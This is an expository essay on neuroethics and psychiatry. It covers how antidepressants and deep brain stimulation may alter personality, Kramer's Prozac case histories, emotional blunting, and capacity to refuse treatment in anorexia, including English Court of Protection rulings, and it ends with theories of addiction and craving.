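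Baylis would say that the couple have lost their equilibrium. The man's refusal to accept the new Joan doesn't show that she is an impostor, and if he insists that she keep being the woman who does the accounts, he may be forcing a role on her. But Joan could regain her equilibrium just by spending her time with people in bars who never knew her before, and it would be odd if that made her story any truer.

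Witt and colleagues would ask what depended on her thrift. If her work for the parish, her savings and her idea of a good marriage depended on it, her husband is right that she has changed as a person. If her thrift came from her love for her grandchildren, and she still loves them, the change may be shallower than he fears. Under the pattern theory, the comparison would also include her easier movement, livelier mood and new company, though the couple could probably agree on those changes and still disagree about the house.

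The questions about agency give the neurologist more to act on. He can ask Joan to restate her husband's objection in terms her husband would accept, to describe her life at seventy without the house, and to put off the sale for a month. If she can't do any of this, the neurologist has reason to look again at the settings. If she can, her husband may still object to the sale. He has a say over the house because he lives there too and may own half of it, but this doesn't entitle him to decide who his wife is.

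## Antidepressants and personality

In his 1993 bestseller *Listening to Prozac*, the American psychiatrist Peter Kramer describes a patient, Tess, who changed faster than her life story could easily explain. She was in her early thirties, had brought up nine younger siblings, and had become a successful manager. She had also had a series of affairs with abusive married men, and she became depressed when the latest one ended. A psychologist provided her psychotherapy, and Kramer handled only her medication.

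Kramer started her on imipramine, an older antidepressant. After a month she was sleeping and eating normally and told him, "I am myself again." In time she no longer met the criteria for depression. But she took a union's attacks personally and sobbed whenever he mentioned the man who had left her, so he suspected that some depression remained. When Prozac came on the market, he switched her to it, hoping to restore her rather than transform her.

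Within weeks of starting the drug, Tess was going on three dates a weekend. She stood up to the union, lost some of her old friends and moved farther from her mother than she had ever lived. She called this a loss of seriousness and found it a relief. Kramer recognized that not everyone would welcome the changes, because her guilty watchfulness over her mother could be seen as a virtue that the drug had weakened.

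Tess stopped taking Prozac after about nine months and did well for another eight. Then, during new union negotiations, she told Kramer "I'm not myself" and asked to have the drug back. He prescribed it, though he wasn't sure that she was ill. It struck him that she had been inhibited and subdued for most of her adult life, and that on imipramine she had called much the same condition being herself. Tess's verdict is harder to explain as induced approval than Joan's, because Tess gave hers after eight months without the drug, while Joan has so far given hers only with the current on.

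Kramer coined the phrase "cosmetic psychopharmacology" while wondering whether he would have given Prozac to a woman who resembled Tess but had never been depressed. In a 2024 interview with The Carlat Report, he defined it as using medication to move someone from one normal state to another that is more desirable or better rewarded socially. Tess is not a clear example because she had been ill.

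### Anecdotes and Kramer's defence

The sociologist Andrew Scull argues in *How Anecdotes Sell Drugs* (2024) that such stories are the only real evidence Kramer offered. He points out that Kramer had always wanted to write novels and rewrote his case histories to make them less medical. Scull also cites an analysis of 73,388 people in trials submitted to the FDA. People on antidepressants improved by 9.8 points on a standard depression scale, compared with 8.0 for those on placebo. This 1.8-point difference suggests that the average patient's response to the drugs is very unlike Tess's.

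In the afterword to the 2023 edition, Kramer admits to "stretching the evidence" and concedes that doctors can't yet adjust personality predictably. Scull finds this inconsistent with the new introduction, where Kramer says almost everything in the book holds up. But the two statements are compatible, because a drug could affect temperament without letting a doctor choose the effect. Kramer takes roughly this position in an interview with the psychiatrist Awais Aftab, *30 Years of Listening to Prozac*. He still thinks antidepressants affect temperament, but the precise drugs he once expected never arrived. He also defends doctors as generally good observers of cause and effect.

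In Scull's retelling, Tess improved slightly on imipramine, but Kramer reported that all her overt symptoms had gone. If Kramer was right, Prozac changed something that a checklist for depression doesn't measure. But he had suspected that some depression remained, and Tess had been in psychotherapy, so her story also fits an ordinary recovery. Critics have told Kramer that he was simply treating undiagnosed dysthymia, a mild depression that lasts for years, and he accepts that this may be partly true. By the end of Tess's treatment he had seen perhaps a dozen people respond as well as she did, which is enough to justify studying whether Prozac does more than relieve depression, but too few to settle it.

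### Traits or mood?

Depression distorts scores on personality questionnaires. *The impact of anxiety and depression levels on the Big Five* cites research in which depressed people scored higher on neuroticism, and lower on extraversion and conscientiousness, as a temporary effect of their illness. According to this explanation, called the state effect hypothesis, their scores should recover when the depression lifts, even if their underlying personality has stayed the same.

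In *Personality change during depression treatment*, Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 240 adults with moderate to severe depression to paroxetine, an SSRI (120 people), placebo (60) or cognitive therapy (60), which teaches patients to question their negative thoughts. The placebo group's mood improved three-quarters as much as the drug group's, according to *SSRIs Produce Positive Changes in Two Personality Traits* in Psychiatric News. Yet the personality traits of people on placebo hardly changed. Their depression scores fell by 1.2 standard deviations, while their neuroticism fell by only 0.18.

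Tang and colleagues compared patients on paroxetine and patients on placebo whose depression had improved equally. The paroxetine group reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism and 3.5 times as much in extraversion. If the trait scores had simply followed mood, the two groups should have changed about equally. Cognitive therapy also changed personality more than placebo did, but its advantage on neuroticism was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for improvement in depression.

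The trial also suggested that the drug might relieve depression partly by changing personality. Paroxetine's advantage over placebo in treating depression was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for the change in either trait. Patients who responded to paroxetine were less likely to relapse if their neuroticism had fallen further, but this was not true of patients who responded to cognitive therapy. In *Effects on Personality May Be Mechanism of Antidepressant Effectiveness*, the US National Institute of Mental Health, which funded the trial, notes that the drug may instead act on a third factor that underlies both mood and personality.

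The figure of 6.8 makes the effect look larger than it is, because the placebo change was close to zero and almost any change looks large by comparison. Matching patients by how much they improved also loses some of the protection of random assignment, since people who recover on placebo may differ from people who recover on a drug. Scull notes that patients in antidepressant trials generally may be able to tell from side effects that they are getting the real drug. Patients who guessed this might also expect their personality to change, which could have affected the personality scores because patients reported these themselves.

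Another problem is that the depression scale counts bodily symptoms such as poor sleep as well as sadness and worry, while neuroticism questionnaires cover only emotions. *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* reports that paroxetine's specific effect was on the psychological symptoms. A patient on paroxetine could therefore improve as much on the depression scale as a patient not taking it, but worry much less. Her neuroticism score would then fall further even if the drug had only treated her depression. The paper interprets its results as consistent with a direct effect on neuroticism, but acknowledges that the measures overlap and calls for replication.

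Trials in people without depression avoid much of this difficulty, because there is no depression to lift. Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues (2012) gave an SSRI or placebo to 80 healthy people who had a parent or sibling with depression (*Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*). They also cite two smaller trials, by Knutson's and Tse's groups, in healthy people without that family history.

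| Trial | Drug and daily dose | People on drug / placebo | Length | Result on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knutson | Paroxetine, 20 mg | 26 / 25 | 4 weeks | More sociable behaviour, less negative emotion |
| Tse | Citalopram, 20 mg | 11 / 9 | 2 weeks | More self-directed |
| Knorr and colleagues | Escitalopram, 10 mg | 41 / 39 | 4 weeks | No significant change in neuroticism or extraversion |

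In the trial by Knorr and colleagues, the drug group became slightly more agreeable, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of traits tested. On one questionnaire, neuroticism fell by 3 points on the drug and rose by 1 on placebo, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.09). On the other, it fell by about 2 points in both groups. The dose was modest and the trial lasted only four weeks, so it can't rule out a small effect, but it is evidence against the idea that SSRIs reliably make healthy people less neurotic.

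More recent work has not settled whether antidepressants themselves reduce neuroticism. In *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, neuroticism also fell among depressed patients on escitalopram, but the trial compared two treatments, so it can't show whether the same would have happened on placebo alone. *How Antidepressants Work* calls reduced neuroticism a respectable explanation of the drugs' benefit, though researchers mention it less often than competing explanations.

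SSRIs probably lower neuroticism in some depressed patients by more than their depression scores would predict. A change like Tess's is more doubtful. The psychologist Brent Roberts, who led an analysis of personality change, told Medical Xpress (2017) that personality can develop but does not dramatically reorganise itself, and that nobody was turning introverts into extraverts.

### Emotional blunting

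Some patients on antidepressants experience emotional blunting, which *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment* (De las Cuevas, 2026) describes as a reduced capacity to feel both positive and negative emotions. It differs from anhedonia, the loss of pleasure that is a core symptom of depression, because sadness and anger fade too. It can also occur in people whose mood is no longer low.

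Blunting may affect what people value more directly than a fall in neuroticism does. *Behavioral and emotional adverse events of drugs* summarises interviews with 38 patients on SSRIs, some of whom spoke of "just not caring" about things that had been important to them. This caused some patients trouble with money or at work, and some felt they were covering up who they really were. Like the man whom stimulation made apathetic, such patients may not care enough to object, so a doctor who waits for complaints could easily miss the problem.

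Estimates of how many patients experience emotional blunting depend heavily on how researchers ask. De las Cuevas gives a typical range of 40% to over 60%, and one international survey found 71%, but people who feel numb may be more likely to answer such surveys. *Prevalence of emotional blunting and its association with childhood adverse experiences* notes that estimates have ranged from 25% to 91% across studies using the same questionnaire. By contrast, in *Important adverse events to be evaluated in antidepressant trials and meta-analyses*, about 12% of people mentioned numbing when asked to describe side effects in their own words.

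It is also hard to know whether the drug or the depression causes emotional blunting. In a survey cited in *Emotional Blunting in Hong Kong Patients with Major Depressive Disorder*, 56% of patients thought depression caused their blunting, while 45% thought their medication was harming their emotions. A trial in 66 healthy volunteers, described in the review *SSRIs*, suggests that the drug can contribute even in people who are not depressed. After at least three weeks on 20 mg of escitalopram, volunteers responded less to rewards and other feedback in two learning tasks than those on placebo.

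Not all patients want their feelings back. One woman in the side-effects survey called the numbing "vexing in good times but beneficial in bad times" and thought the relief from depression outweighed it. The same person may welcome numbing in a crisis and resent it a year later. De las Cuevas warns that a doctor who mistakes blunting for leftover depression may raise the dose, when lowering it or changing the drug might help. Kramer, who once wrote mostly about patients like Tess, now acknowledges that SSRIs can make people bland or apathetic. He remembers an angry, rebellious student who disliked losing his rough edges on Prozac and told him, "This isn't me."

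### After stopping the drug

That student could stop taking Prozac to find out who he was without it, but the result might mislead him. A person who becomes anxious and tearful after stopping may be relapsing, returning to a lifelong temperament, or in withdrawal as the brain adjusts to the missing drug. Kramer told Aftab that doctors may mistake withdrawal for returning illness and keep patients on medication for the wrong reason. Patients can similarly mistake two weeks of withdrawal anxiety for their real personality.

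Researchers dispute how often withdrawal occurs. Dolan (2025), in *Antidepressant withdrawal symptoms may be more common and more severe*, reports on a reanalysis that challenged a reassuring 2024 review. The reanalysis found that more than half of patients reported symptoms in studies that looked for them systematically.

Timing can help a doctor distinguish withdrawal from relapse. Withdrawal usually starts within days or weeks of a dose reduction, often with dizziness or other bodily symptoms that were not part of the original illness, and it tends to ease quickly if the patient restarts the drug. Relapse more often builds gradually. Tess had been off Prozac for eight months, so withdrawal is unlikely to explain why she felt she was not herself. Relapse and her old temperament are both plausible explanations, and Kramer never claimed to know which was correct.

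Kramer reduces the dose by about 20% at a time over a year, which makes withdrawal less likely but leaves time for much else in a patient's life to change. A clinician can compare Joan with and without stimulation far more quickly. Even long after stopping the pills, a patient may not return to who they were before taking them. *It's taken away the most fundamental things about being human* reports interviews with people who had lasting sexual problems after SSRIs, many of whom also described emotional numbness. One theme in their accounts was the question "who am I now?", which stopping the drugs had not settled. The interviews can't establish that the drugs caused the numbness.

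### Elliott, DeGrazia and Levy

The bioethicist Carl Elliott has a different worry, which would remain even if the drugs worked perfectly. He imagines an accountant in suburban Illinois who looks at his house and his lawnmower one day and wonders if this is all there is. Prozac might make the accountant feel better. But Elliott thinks alienation can be a fitting response to a person's life, so a drug that removes it may keep the person from noticing something they should. He also objects that a new personality, even a better one, would not be the patient's own.

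David DeGrazia answers the second objection with the example of Marina, a woman who wants Prozac to make her more outgoing, confident and decisive. DeGrazia thinks that if she chooses this project honestly and for her own reasons, the resulting personality can be hers, just as it could be if she had changed through psychotherapy. In his view, she would be using the drug as a tool to create herself. This defence depends on Marina's reasons. If she takes Prozac only because her employer rewards bold people, the project is less clearly her own.

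Neil Levy argues that we can decide whether antidepressants threaten authenticity without first settling whether the self is discovered or created. People can use a drug to create themselves, but someone who believes in a self to discover may also find that illness or unlucky brain chemistry has been hiding it, and that medication lets her live as the person she was all along. Tess said something similar. Neither ideal therefore rules out antidepressants in principle, though Levy's argument doesn't settle whether the rebellious student was wrong to want his rough edges back.

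None of this fully answers the point about the accountant, because a person's contented self can be authentic even if they don't see what is wrong with their life. Kramer asked whether such worries just treat melancholy as morally superior to cheerfulness. His question has some merit, and Tess is a good counterexample to the idea that Prozac reconciles people to their circumstances, because on the drug she stopped putting up with degrading affairs and changed how she lived. Elliott's worry is stronger for patients with emotional blunting. If the accountant no longer cares that his work is pointless, he has lost a reason to look for something better. His doctor should find out whether this has happened instead of assuming that he has recovered.

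### Feeling real and feeling in control

People who take antidepressants often think about authenticity in more practical terms. In *The Importance of Feeling Authentic on Antidepressants* (2018), the bioethicist Tamara Kayali Browne draws on interviews with women diagnosed with depression or bipolar disorder. Some felt less real on medication, even when it improved their mood, because the drug seemed to control them. "Wendy" said that on the drug she was herself but "altered by an outside agent", so she did not consider that person really her. Women who felt this way stopped taking drugs that had helped them.

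Other women felt more real on medication because it gave them back control over their thoughts and feelings. A third group felt like themselves whether depressed or well, on or off drugs, because they always kept some sense of control. Browne concludes that whether a woman feels authentic depends more on her sense of control than on whether she is taking a drug. Philosophers have more often held the reverse, that people are autonomous to the extent that their actions express their real selves.

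Browne's finding fits Tess, who said that Prozac gave her confidence in her own judgment. But a feeling of control can be mistaken, as it often is in mania, so the finding explains why people feel authentic but doesn't show that they are. Doctors can still use it when a patient says that the pills work but she isn't herself. She may be about to stop taking them, and asking what she feels unable to control could reveal a problem that a different dose or drug would solve.

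### People who are not ill

Someone with severe depression can weigh a change of temperament against relief from an illness that may be ruining or endangering her life. Someone who has never been ill gets no such relief, so if Marina takes an SSRI only to become bolder, the change in personality alone has to outweigh the risks of sexual side effects, blunting and withdrawal. Kramer told The Carlat Report that studies have found better leadership and cooperation in healthy people on SSRIs. But the small trials of personality traits conflict, and they lasted weeks, whereas Marina might take the drug for years. It is therefore uncertain whether the drug would make her bolder, even if DeGrazia is right that the project would be her own.

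Antidepressant use by healthy people could also put pressure on others to take the drugs. Kramer worried that if the effects were reliable, an employer might tell a hesitant worker to take the medicine or lose the job. A doctor treating depression can at least cite the patient's own suffering as the reason for the prescription.

The line between the two uses is not always clear. Kramer foresaw that doctors might blur it by classifying ever milder states as illnesses once a drug seemed to help with them, and Scull complains that most of the patients in the book had only mild problems to begin with. Tess's second prescription could have been early treatment for a relapse or help in dealing with a difficult labor union. Kramer admitted that he could have justified it as treatment for a relapse, but he thought he was really treating her sensitivity to conflict and her damaged self-esteem.

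## Anorexia nervosa and the capacity to refuse treatment

People with anorexia nervosa eat so little that they become dangerously thin, and they are intensely afraid of gaining weight. Many do not want treatment, even when it could save their lives. A woman with anorexia may know that she could die, describe what tube feeding involves, compare it with the alternatives and still refuse, because being thin matters more to her than surviving. She seems to have all four abilities that make up capacity. Her doctors may still suspect that the illness made her value thinness more than survival, and that she would no longer do so if she recovered.

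### Interviews about thinness and death

Researchers usually assess capacity with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), a semi-structured interview that tests the four abilities by asking about the patient's own disorder and a proposed treatment. The patient can score up to 6 points for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. There is no pass mark, so the interviewer has to judge whether her abilities are good enough for the decision she faces.

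Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart suspected from clinical experience that the MacCAT-T might miss something in anorexia. They and a colleague gave the test to ten patients, girls and young women aged 13 to 21, and also interviewed them at length. The patients generally did well on the test. But in the interviews, one said that dying had not bothered her so long as she was thin. Another said she had not wanted to die, but losing weight had mattered more. When the researchers asked what would be different if the anorexia disappeared, one patient said everything would, including her personality.

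Tan and her colleagues called such priorities "pathological values", meaning values that come from the disorder rather than from the person. Anorexia had also affected some patients' concentration and beliefs, so values were not the only possible problem. The researchers concluded that anorexia might compromise capacity in ways the MacCAT-T does not detect. Vollmann (2006), in *But I Don't Feel It*, found this conclusion interesting because the MacCAT-T had identified more patients with dementia, depression and schizophrenia as impaired than clinical judgment had.

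Ten patients are too few to show how common such values are, and a larger study suggests that the MacCAT-T detects more than these interviews implied. *Assessment of mental capacity to consent to treatment in anorexia* compared the test with clinicians' own judgment in 70 women, who had been ill for an average of 8.6 years. Clinicians judged that 24 had diminished capacity, and the MacCAT-T identified 25, though the two methods may not have picked out the same women. *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa* (Van Elburg, Danner and colleagues, 2021) traces the diminished capacity mainly to poor appreciation.

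### Should capacity ignore values?

Doctors could accept that the woman who prefers thinness to survival has capacity. Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues (2016), in *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, imagine a man who refuses at least two weeks of hospital treatment because he doesn't want to leave his plants. Doctors can respect his refusal without sharing his priorities, as long as he understands the risk and has thought about it. If doctors could declare him incapable because of what he cares about, they could do the same to anyone whose way of life they found strange. *The ability to value* (2024) applies this principle to anorexia and holds that clinicians should not decide which values are correct.

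It is difficult to keep values out of capacity assessments. English law requires a patient to be able to "use or weigh" the relevant information, and some of the writers whom Hermann and colleagues review argue that nobody can judge this without a view of how much each fact should count. A defender of neutrality could reply that a patient can weigh a fact without giving it the weight it should have. A patient who lets the risk of death count against staying thin, but still ranks thinness higher, has weighed the risk, while a patient whose fear of food prevents the risk from counting at all has not. The distinction seems sound, but both patients refuse to eat and may give the same reasons, so an assessor would have to find out whether anything could change their minds.

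### Values that come from an illness

The idea of pathological values is supposed to disqualify a patient's value because her illness caused it, without judging what she cares about. A jockey may also value a low weight more than is good for him, but his value doesn't come from an illness. Hermann and colleagues note that the overvaluation of thinness is likely to fade when the disorder does.

The argument can easily become circular. Doctors diagnose anorexia partly from the importance a patient gives to her weight, so saying that she values thinness because she has anorexia explains very little. Doctors may call the value pathological only because they reject it. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* (2023) highlights a related criticism, that assessors presume incapacity from the diagnosis and don't engage with the patient's reasoning.

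Surveys give this suspicion some support. In *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, a British survey, 72% of respondents agreed that refusing treatment reflects the illness and not fully the patient's true wishes. In *Indications for involuntary hospitalization for refusal of treatment in severe anorexia nervosa*, members of Japanese mental health review boards assessed a written case. Forty-eight thought the patient had full or reasonably good capacity, but 40 of them would still not have respected her refusal. They may have had other legal or moral reasons for overruling her, but they clearly did not consider capacity a sufficient reason to respect her refusal.

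Defenders of the idea can point to evidence other than disapproval. If a girl cared about friends and music until she was fourteen, then began to starve herself and ranked thinness above both, the timing suggests that the illness changed her priorities. Malnutrition also affects the brain, as *First, do no harm* (2022) stresses. Timing alone isn't enough, because a religious conversion can change someone's priorities just as quickly, and converts sometimes lose their faith later. But many patients distinguish their real self from an "anorexic" one, according to research that Hermann and colleagues cite. When a patient says that the wish to be thin isn't really hers, doctors who agree with her are not imposing their own values.

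This reply doesn't help with patients whose anorexia is ego-syntonic. Some of them can no longer imagine being without the illness. Doctors who call these patients' values pathological have to rely on the diagnosis and the history, and must still explain why a value with that history shouldn't count.

### Appreciation and emotion

Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum, who developed the MacCAT-T, replied in 2006 that capacity needs no extra criterion. In their view, patients whose anorexia impairs their decisions already fail the appreciation criterion. A woman who is emaciated but believes she is fat is not applying the facts to herself, and neither is a woman who accepts that anorexia kills people but is certain it won't kill her. The study of 70 women partly supports their view, since poor appreciation was the main problem it found.

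Hermann and colleagues object that this reply confuses values with beliefs. Grisso and Appelbaum can explain why a woman who thinks she is fat lacks capacity, because she is wrong about a fact. Anorexia is puzzling because of the woman who knows that she is skeletal and may die but prefers to stay as she is, since she may not be mistaken about any fact.

The philosopher Louis Charland had argued that appreciation requires emotion as well as belief, and returned to the subject in *Anorexia and the MacCAT-T Test for Mental Competence* (2007), a commentary on the interviews. If he is right, a patient who calmly says she would rather die thin may know that she is likely to die without grasping what death would mean for her. This would explain how she could do well in an interview that mostly tests her thinking. But researchers have no agreed way to measure emotional appreciation. Hermann and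 colleagues also discuss the worry that a standard based on emotion would unfairly fail autistic people, or anyone else who usually decides without much feeling.

Van Elburg and colleagues suspect that difficulty regulating emotion and tolerating uncertainty contributes to poor appreciation in anorexia. They have not yet shown this, but the study of 70 women found that appreciation remained worse in the group with diminished capacity even when those patients gained weight. Feeding a patient may therefore save her life without restoring her capacity, and doctors can't assume that she will see her earlier refusal differently once she weighs more.

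### Wanting to eat and wanting to be thin

Van Elburg and colleagues describe a fictional patient, Emma, who is 39 and has had anorexia since she was 15. Her body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) is 13, compared with at least 18.5 for a healthy adult. She doesn't want to die, but she can't meaningfully change how she eats.

Pugh and colleagues' distinction between authentic traits and authentic values helps explain why Emma's case is less troubling than an ego-syntonic one. Her behaviour resembles the unwanted sexual urges of the man with Parkinson's disease. If Emma wants help to eat, giving it serves values she already has. A woman who wants above all to be thin decides about treatment using the disputed value, so her refusal is weaker evidence of what she would choose without the illness's influence.

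Pugh and colleagues nevertheless reject the rule that pathological values are always inauthentic, because it lets doctors decide which values are the patient's own. They also would not count whatever she feels at the time as authentic. On their coherence account, her wish to be thin is authentic only if it fits with her other long-standing values. They think this may be true of some people who have been ill for many years, because they have built a coherent character around the wish.

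*How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values*, an interview study, shows how this could happen. Participants saw extreme thinness as a sign of self-control, discipline and hard work. "Emily", who described herself as competitive, said that "to be the thinnest person in the room is quite an achievement". But they also said that anorexia kept them from living by some of their values about relationships. A clinician who applied the coherence account to them would often get a mixed answer. Even a clear answer wouldn't establish capacity, because a woman may authentically value thinness and still be too frightened of food to weigh the risk of death.

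### Deep brain stimulation for anorexia

Surgeons have tried DBS in a small number of people with severe anorexia after other treatments had failed. Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015), in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, distinguish three ways it might work, through desire, control or emotion. They argue that the mechanism matters for the patient's autonomy and identity, and it affects what a surgeon has to ask before operating.

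If deep brain stimulation weakens a patient's desire to be thin, it changes the value she has been basing her decisions on. She may agree to this because she also wants to work or have children, and on the coherence account that reason would help make the change her own. A patient who has no wish to change would have to consent to wanting what she now rejects, and it is hard to see what reason of her own she could have to do so.

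If stimulation improves control, it helps someone like Emma do what she already wants to do. This threatens her identity much less, but her lack of control could affect her consent. She might want the operation for months and refuse it in panic on the morning of surgery. The surgeon couldn't operate on her just because she had agreed earlier. He or she would need to know whether Emma had changed her mind or still wanted the operation but was unable to go through with it.

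Effects on emotion are the hardest to explain to a patient in advance. If stimulation reduces her fear or lifts her mood, she may start to eat and her priorities may shift later, but nobody can tell her which priorities will change. The emotions the treatment is meant to change may also influence whether she consents. Fear of weight gain could lead her to refuse, and despair could lead her to accept almost any risk.

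Maslen and colleagues add that, in limited circumstances, just offering DBS could put pressure on a patient. A woman who expects doctors to force-feed her, for example, might agree to brain surgery to avoid it. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, an ethical framework from Oxford, calls for an independent assessment of competence. It recommends a standard test followed by a detailed discussion of the patient's motives, hopes and expectations.

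The trial results don't yet show which mechanism is at work. *Biological treatments for co-occurring eating disorders and psychological trauma* describes a trial of 16 patients in Toronto whose average BMI rose from 13.8 to 17.3 after a year. Two patients had seizures, and another needed the device removed because of an infection. NeuroNews' *Deep brain stimulation treatment for chronic anorexia is safe* reports that six patients reached a normal BMI and that psychological symptoms improved before weight did. This order fits an effect on emotion, but the patients knew they were receiving stimulation, so hope may also have improved their symptoms. One woman asked the team to switch off her stimulator after nine months because of discomfort related to regaining weight. If she disliked the weight itself, the treatment had changed her body more than her values.

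*Deep Brain Stimulation of the Nucleus Accumbens in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa*, an Oxford pilot study of seven patients, found no significant change in average BMI. Three patients responded, and all three had developed OCD before anorexia. Perhaps the stimulation mainly relieved compulsions, but three patients are too few to tell.

*Efficacy and safety of deep brain stimulation for treatment-refractory anorexia nervosa* pooled four uncontrolled trials with 56 participants and found a large average gain in BMI (effect size 1.13). *Weight restoration in patients with anorexia nervosa after stereotactic surgery* (2025) still calls the treatment investigational. *Nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation in adult patients* is a March 2025 protocol for a trial that would follow patients for two years and measure their quality of life and emotional processing as well as their weight. That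 trial also has no comparison group, so it won't show how much of any change comes from the stimulation.

### Patients who later agree

Doctors often hope that patients pressured into treatment for anorexia will be grateful afterwards. Angela Guarda and colleagues (2007) tested part of this hope with 139 patients admitted to an American hospital for eating disorders. On arrival, 46 said they didn't need to be there. Two weeks later, 20 of those 46 (43%) said they did need to be there.

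This is a substantial change in a short time, so a refusal on admission may not be a settled view. But more than half of those who had objected still disagreed after two weeks. The sample also included people with eating disorders other than anorexia, and most of the patients had never denied needing admission. Some may have changed their answer because they had started to recover or had got to know the staff, and others because they thought agreeing would help them go home sooner. Some of the agreement may also be induced approval.

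Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010) interviewed 29 young women for *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*. The women's feelings about compulsion depended less on how much freedom they had lost than on their relationships with their parents and the professionals treating them. Doctors therefore have reason to preserve a patient's trust even when they overrule her refusal of treatment. If she is later grateful, that doesn't prove she lacked capacity when she refused.

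### English rulings since *Re E*

In England and Wales, the Court of Protection decides disputed cases about adults who may lack capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a judge asks whether an impairment of the patient's mind prevents her from understanding, retaining, using or weighing the relevant information, or from communicating a decision. If so, the judge decides what is in her best interests, taking her wishes into account. The Act's code of practice gives the example of anorexia, in which someone may understand the consequences of not eating but be unable to resist the compulsion not to eat.

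*Re E* (2012) concerned a 32-year-old former medical student who had almost stopped eating and had signed an advance decision refusing life-prolonging treatment. Mr Justice Peter Jackson ruled that E lacked capacity because an "obsessive fear of weight gain" overpowered all her other thoughts (quoted in *Problems of Control*). He found that she had probably also lacked capacity when she signed the document, and he authorised doctors to feed her by force. He acknowledged that a person with severe anorexia may be in a Catch-22, because her decision not to eat seems to prove that she can't decide.

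Judges have continued to find that patients with severe anorexia lack capacity to make decisions about food, but courts have often ruled against forcing these patients to eat. Later in 2012, the court considered the case of Ms L, whose BMI was 7.7. Her doctors thought feeding her by force would almost certainly kill her, and the judge ruled that it was not in her best interests. The judge also found that she could make her own decisions about antibiotics and pain relief. In 2014, another judge ruled that Ms X could decide whether to drink alcohol, which was destroying her liver, but not whether to accept treatment for anorexia. He still decided against forcing that treatment on her.

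These distinctions are the best answer to the charge that courts treat everyone with anorexia as generally incapable, but they don't remove the circularity about food. *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (Open Justice Court of Protection, 2024) quotes a member of the public who observed a hearing about a woman called "Pam" and was surprised by how much trouble the psychiatrists had in showing that she lacked capacity. The observer asked whether any patient with anorexia could pass the capacity test. The reply was that anorexia can severely disrupt thinking about food and weight while largely sparing other subjects. This may well be true of Pam, but it doesn't identify what a patient with anorexia would have to say or do to show that she could decide about food.

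The case of "Patricia" shows how much can then depend on the judge's view of her best interests. In 2023, when Patricia was 23, Mr Justice Moor ruled that doctors should not feed her against her wishes. Her family went back to court, and in 2025 Mrs Justice Arbuthnot lifted that restriction, allowing doctors to treat her despite her objections. Both judges treated her as lacking capacity, but they disagreed about whether forced treatment offered enough hope to justify what it would do to her.

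### The dispute over "terminal anorexia"

In 2022, Jennifer Gaudiani, Alyssa Bogetz and Joel Yager proposed that doctors recognise some cases of anorexia as terminal. The patient would have to be at least 30, have persisted with high-quality treatment, and state clearly and consistently that she understood further treatment to be futile and accepted that she would die. She would also need decision-making capacity, which many people doubt these patients have.

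*First, do no harm* argues that patients may recite the risks and alternatives perfectly without appreciating that these apply to them, and that a local psychiatrist may lack the expertise to notice. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* defends the proposal by citing the study of 70 women, most of whom had full capacity by either method. The study is good evidence against presuming that every patient with anorexia lacks capacity, but it can't reassure critics who think the MacCAT-T misses the problem. The women were also 27 on average and were not deciding whether to stop treatment and die.

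The label might also influence the choice it is supposed to describe. *‘Terminal anorexia’* (2023), written from lived experience, warns that people with very low self-esteem may measure their worth by how ill they can become, so the diagnosis could become a goal. A woman who appeared to accept death with full capacity might then be trying to be the sickest patient, and a doctor who confirmed that her illness was terminal would have helped her reach that goal.

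## Addiction and treatments that reduce craving

Many people with an addiction want to stop craving a drug they have decided to give up, whereas some people with anorexia want to keep the desire that endangers their lives. A treatment that weakens the craving therefore seems to help people with an addiction do what they have decided to do. This justification fits some patients better than others, because people can change their minds about a drug within hours, and some can't imagine who they would be without it.

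### Wanting without liking

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge defend an idea they first proposed in 1993, that addiction makes people want a drug more without making them like it more. Liking is the pleasure a reward brings. They use "wanting" to mean a dopamine-dependent pull towards a reward, which the sight or thought of the reward can trigger. A person can feel this pull towards something she has sincerely decided to avoid.

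Rats, like babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet. When researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the reward areas of rats' brains, the rats no longer ate or drank on their own, but they still licked their lips at a sweet solution. In another experiment, researchers stimulated the amygdala, a brain area involved in emotion, when rats encountered a rod that gave mild shocks. The rats kept going back to touch the rod, and even climbed over a barrier to reach it, though the shocks remained unpleasant.

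According to the theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of susceptible people react more strongly to anything they associate with the drug. The stronger reaction can last for years, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended. The theory doesn't require that they stop enjoying the drug. In a ten-year study that Robinson and Berridge cite, drinkers who developed alcohol use disorder (the current diagnosis for alcohol addiction) wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high.

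People may be drawn to a drug without realizing it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more often.

Other researchers, including the neuroscientist George Koob, think people with addictions take drugs mainly to escape the distress of being without them. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but point out that people also relapse when they are not in distress. The disagreement also matters for ethics, because someone might on reflection defend drinking to relieve misery, whereas an urge set off by walking past a pub is hardly a reason to drink.

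### The unwilling addict and the willing one

Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain. He has a second-order desire that the wish to abstain prevail, and when he takes the drug anyway, he feels that a force other than his own will has defeated him. A doctor who treats the craving therefore helps him in a struggle he was already having, which is the usual justification for such treatment.

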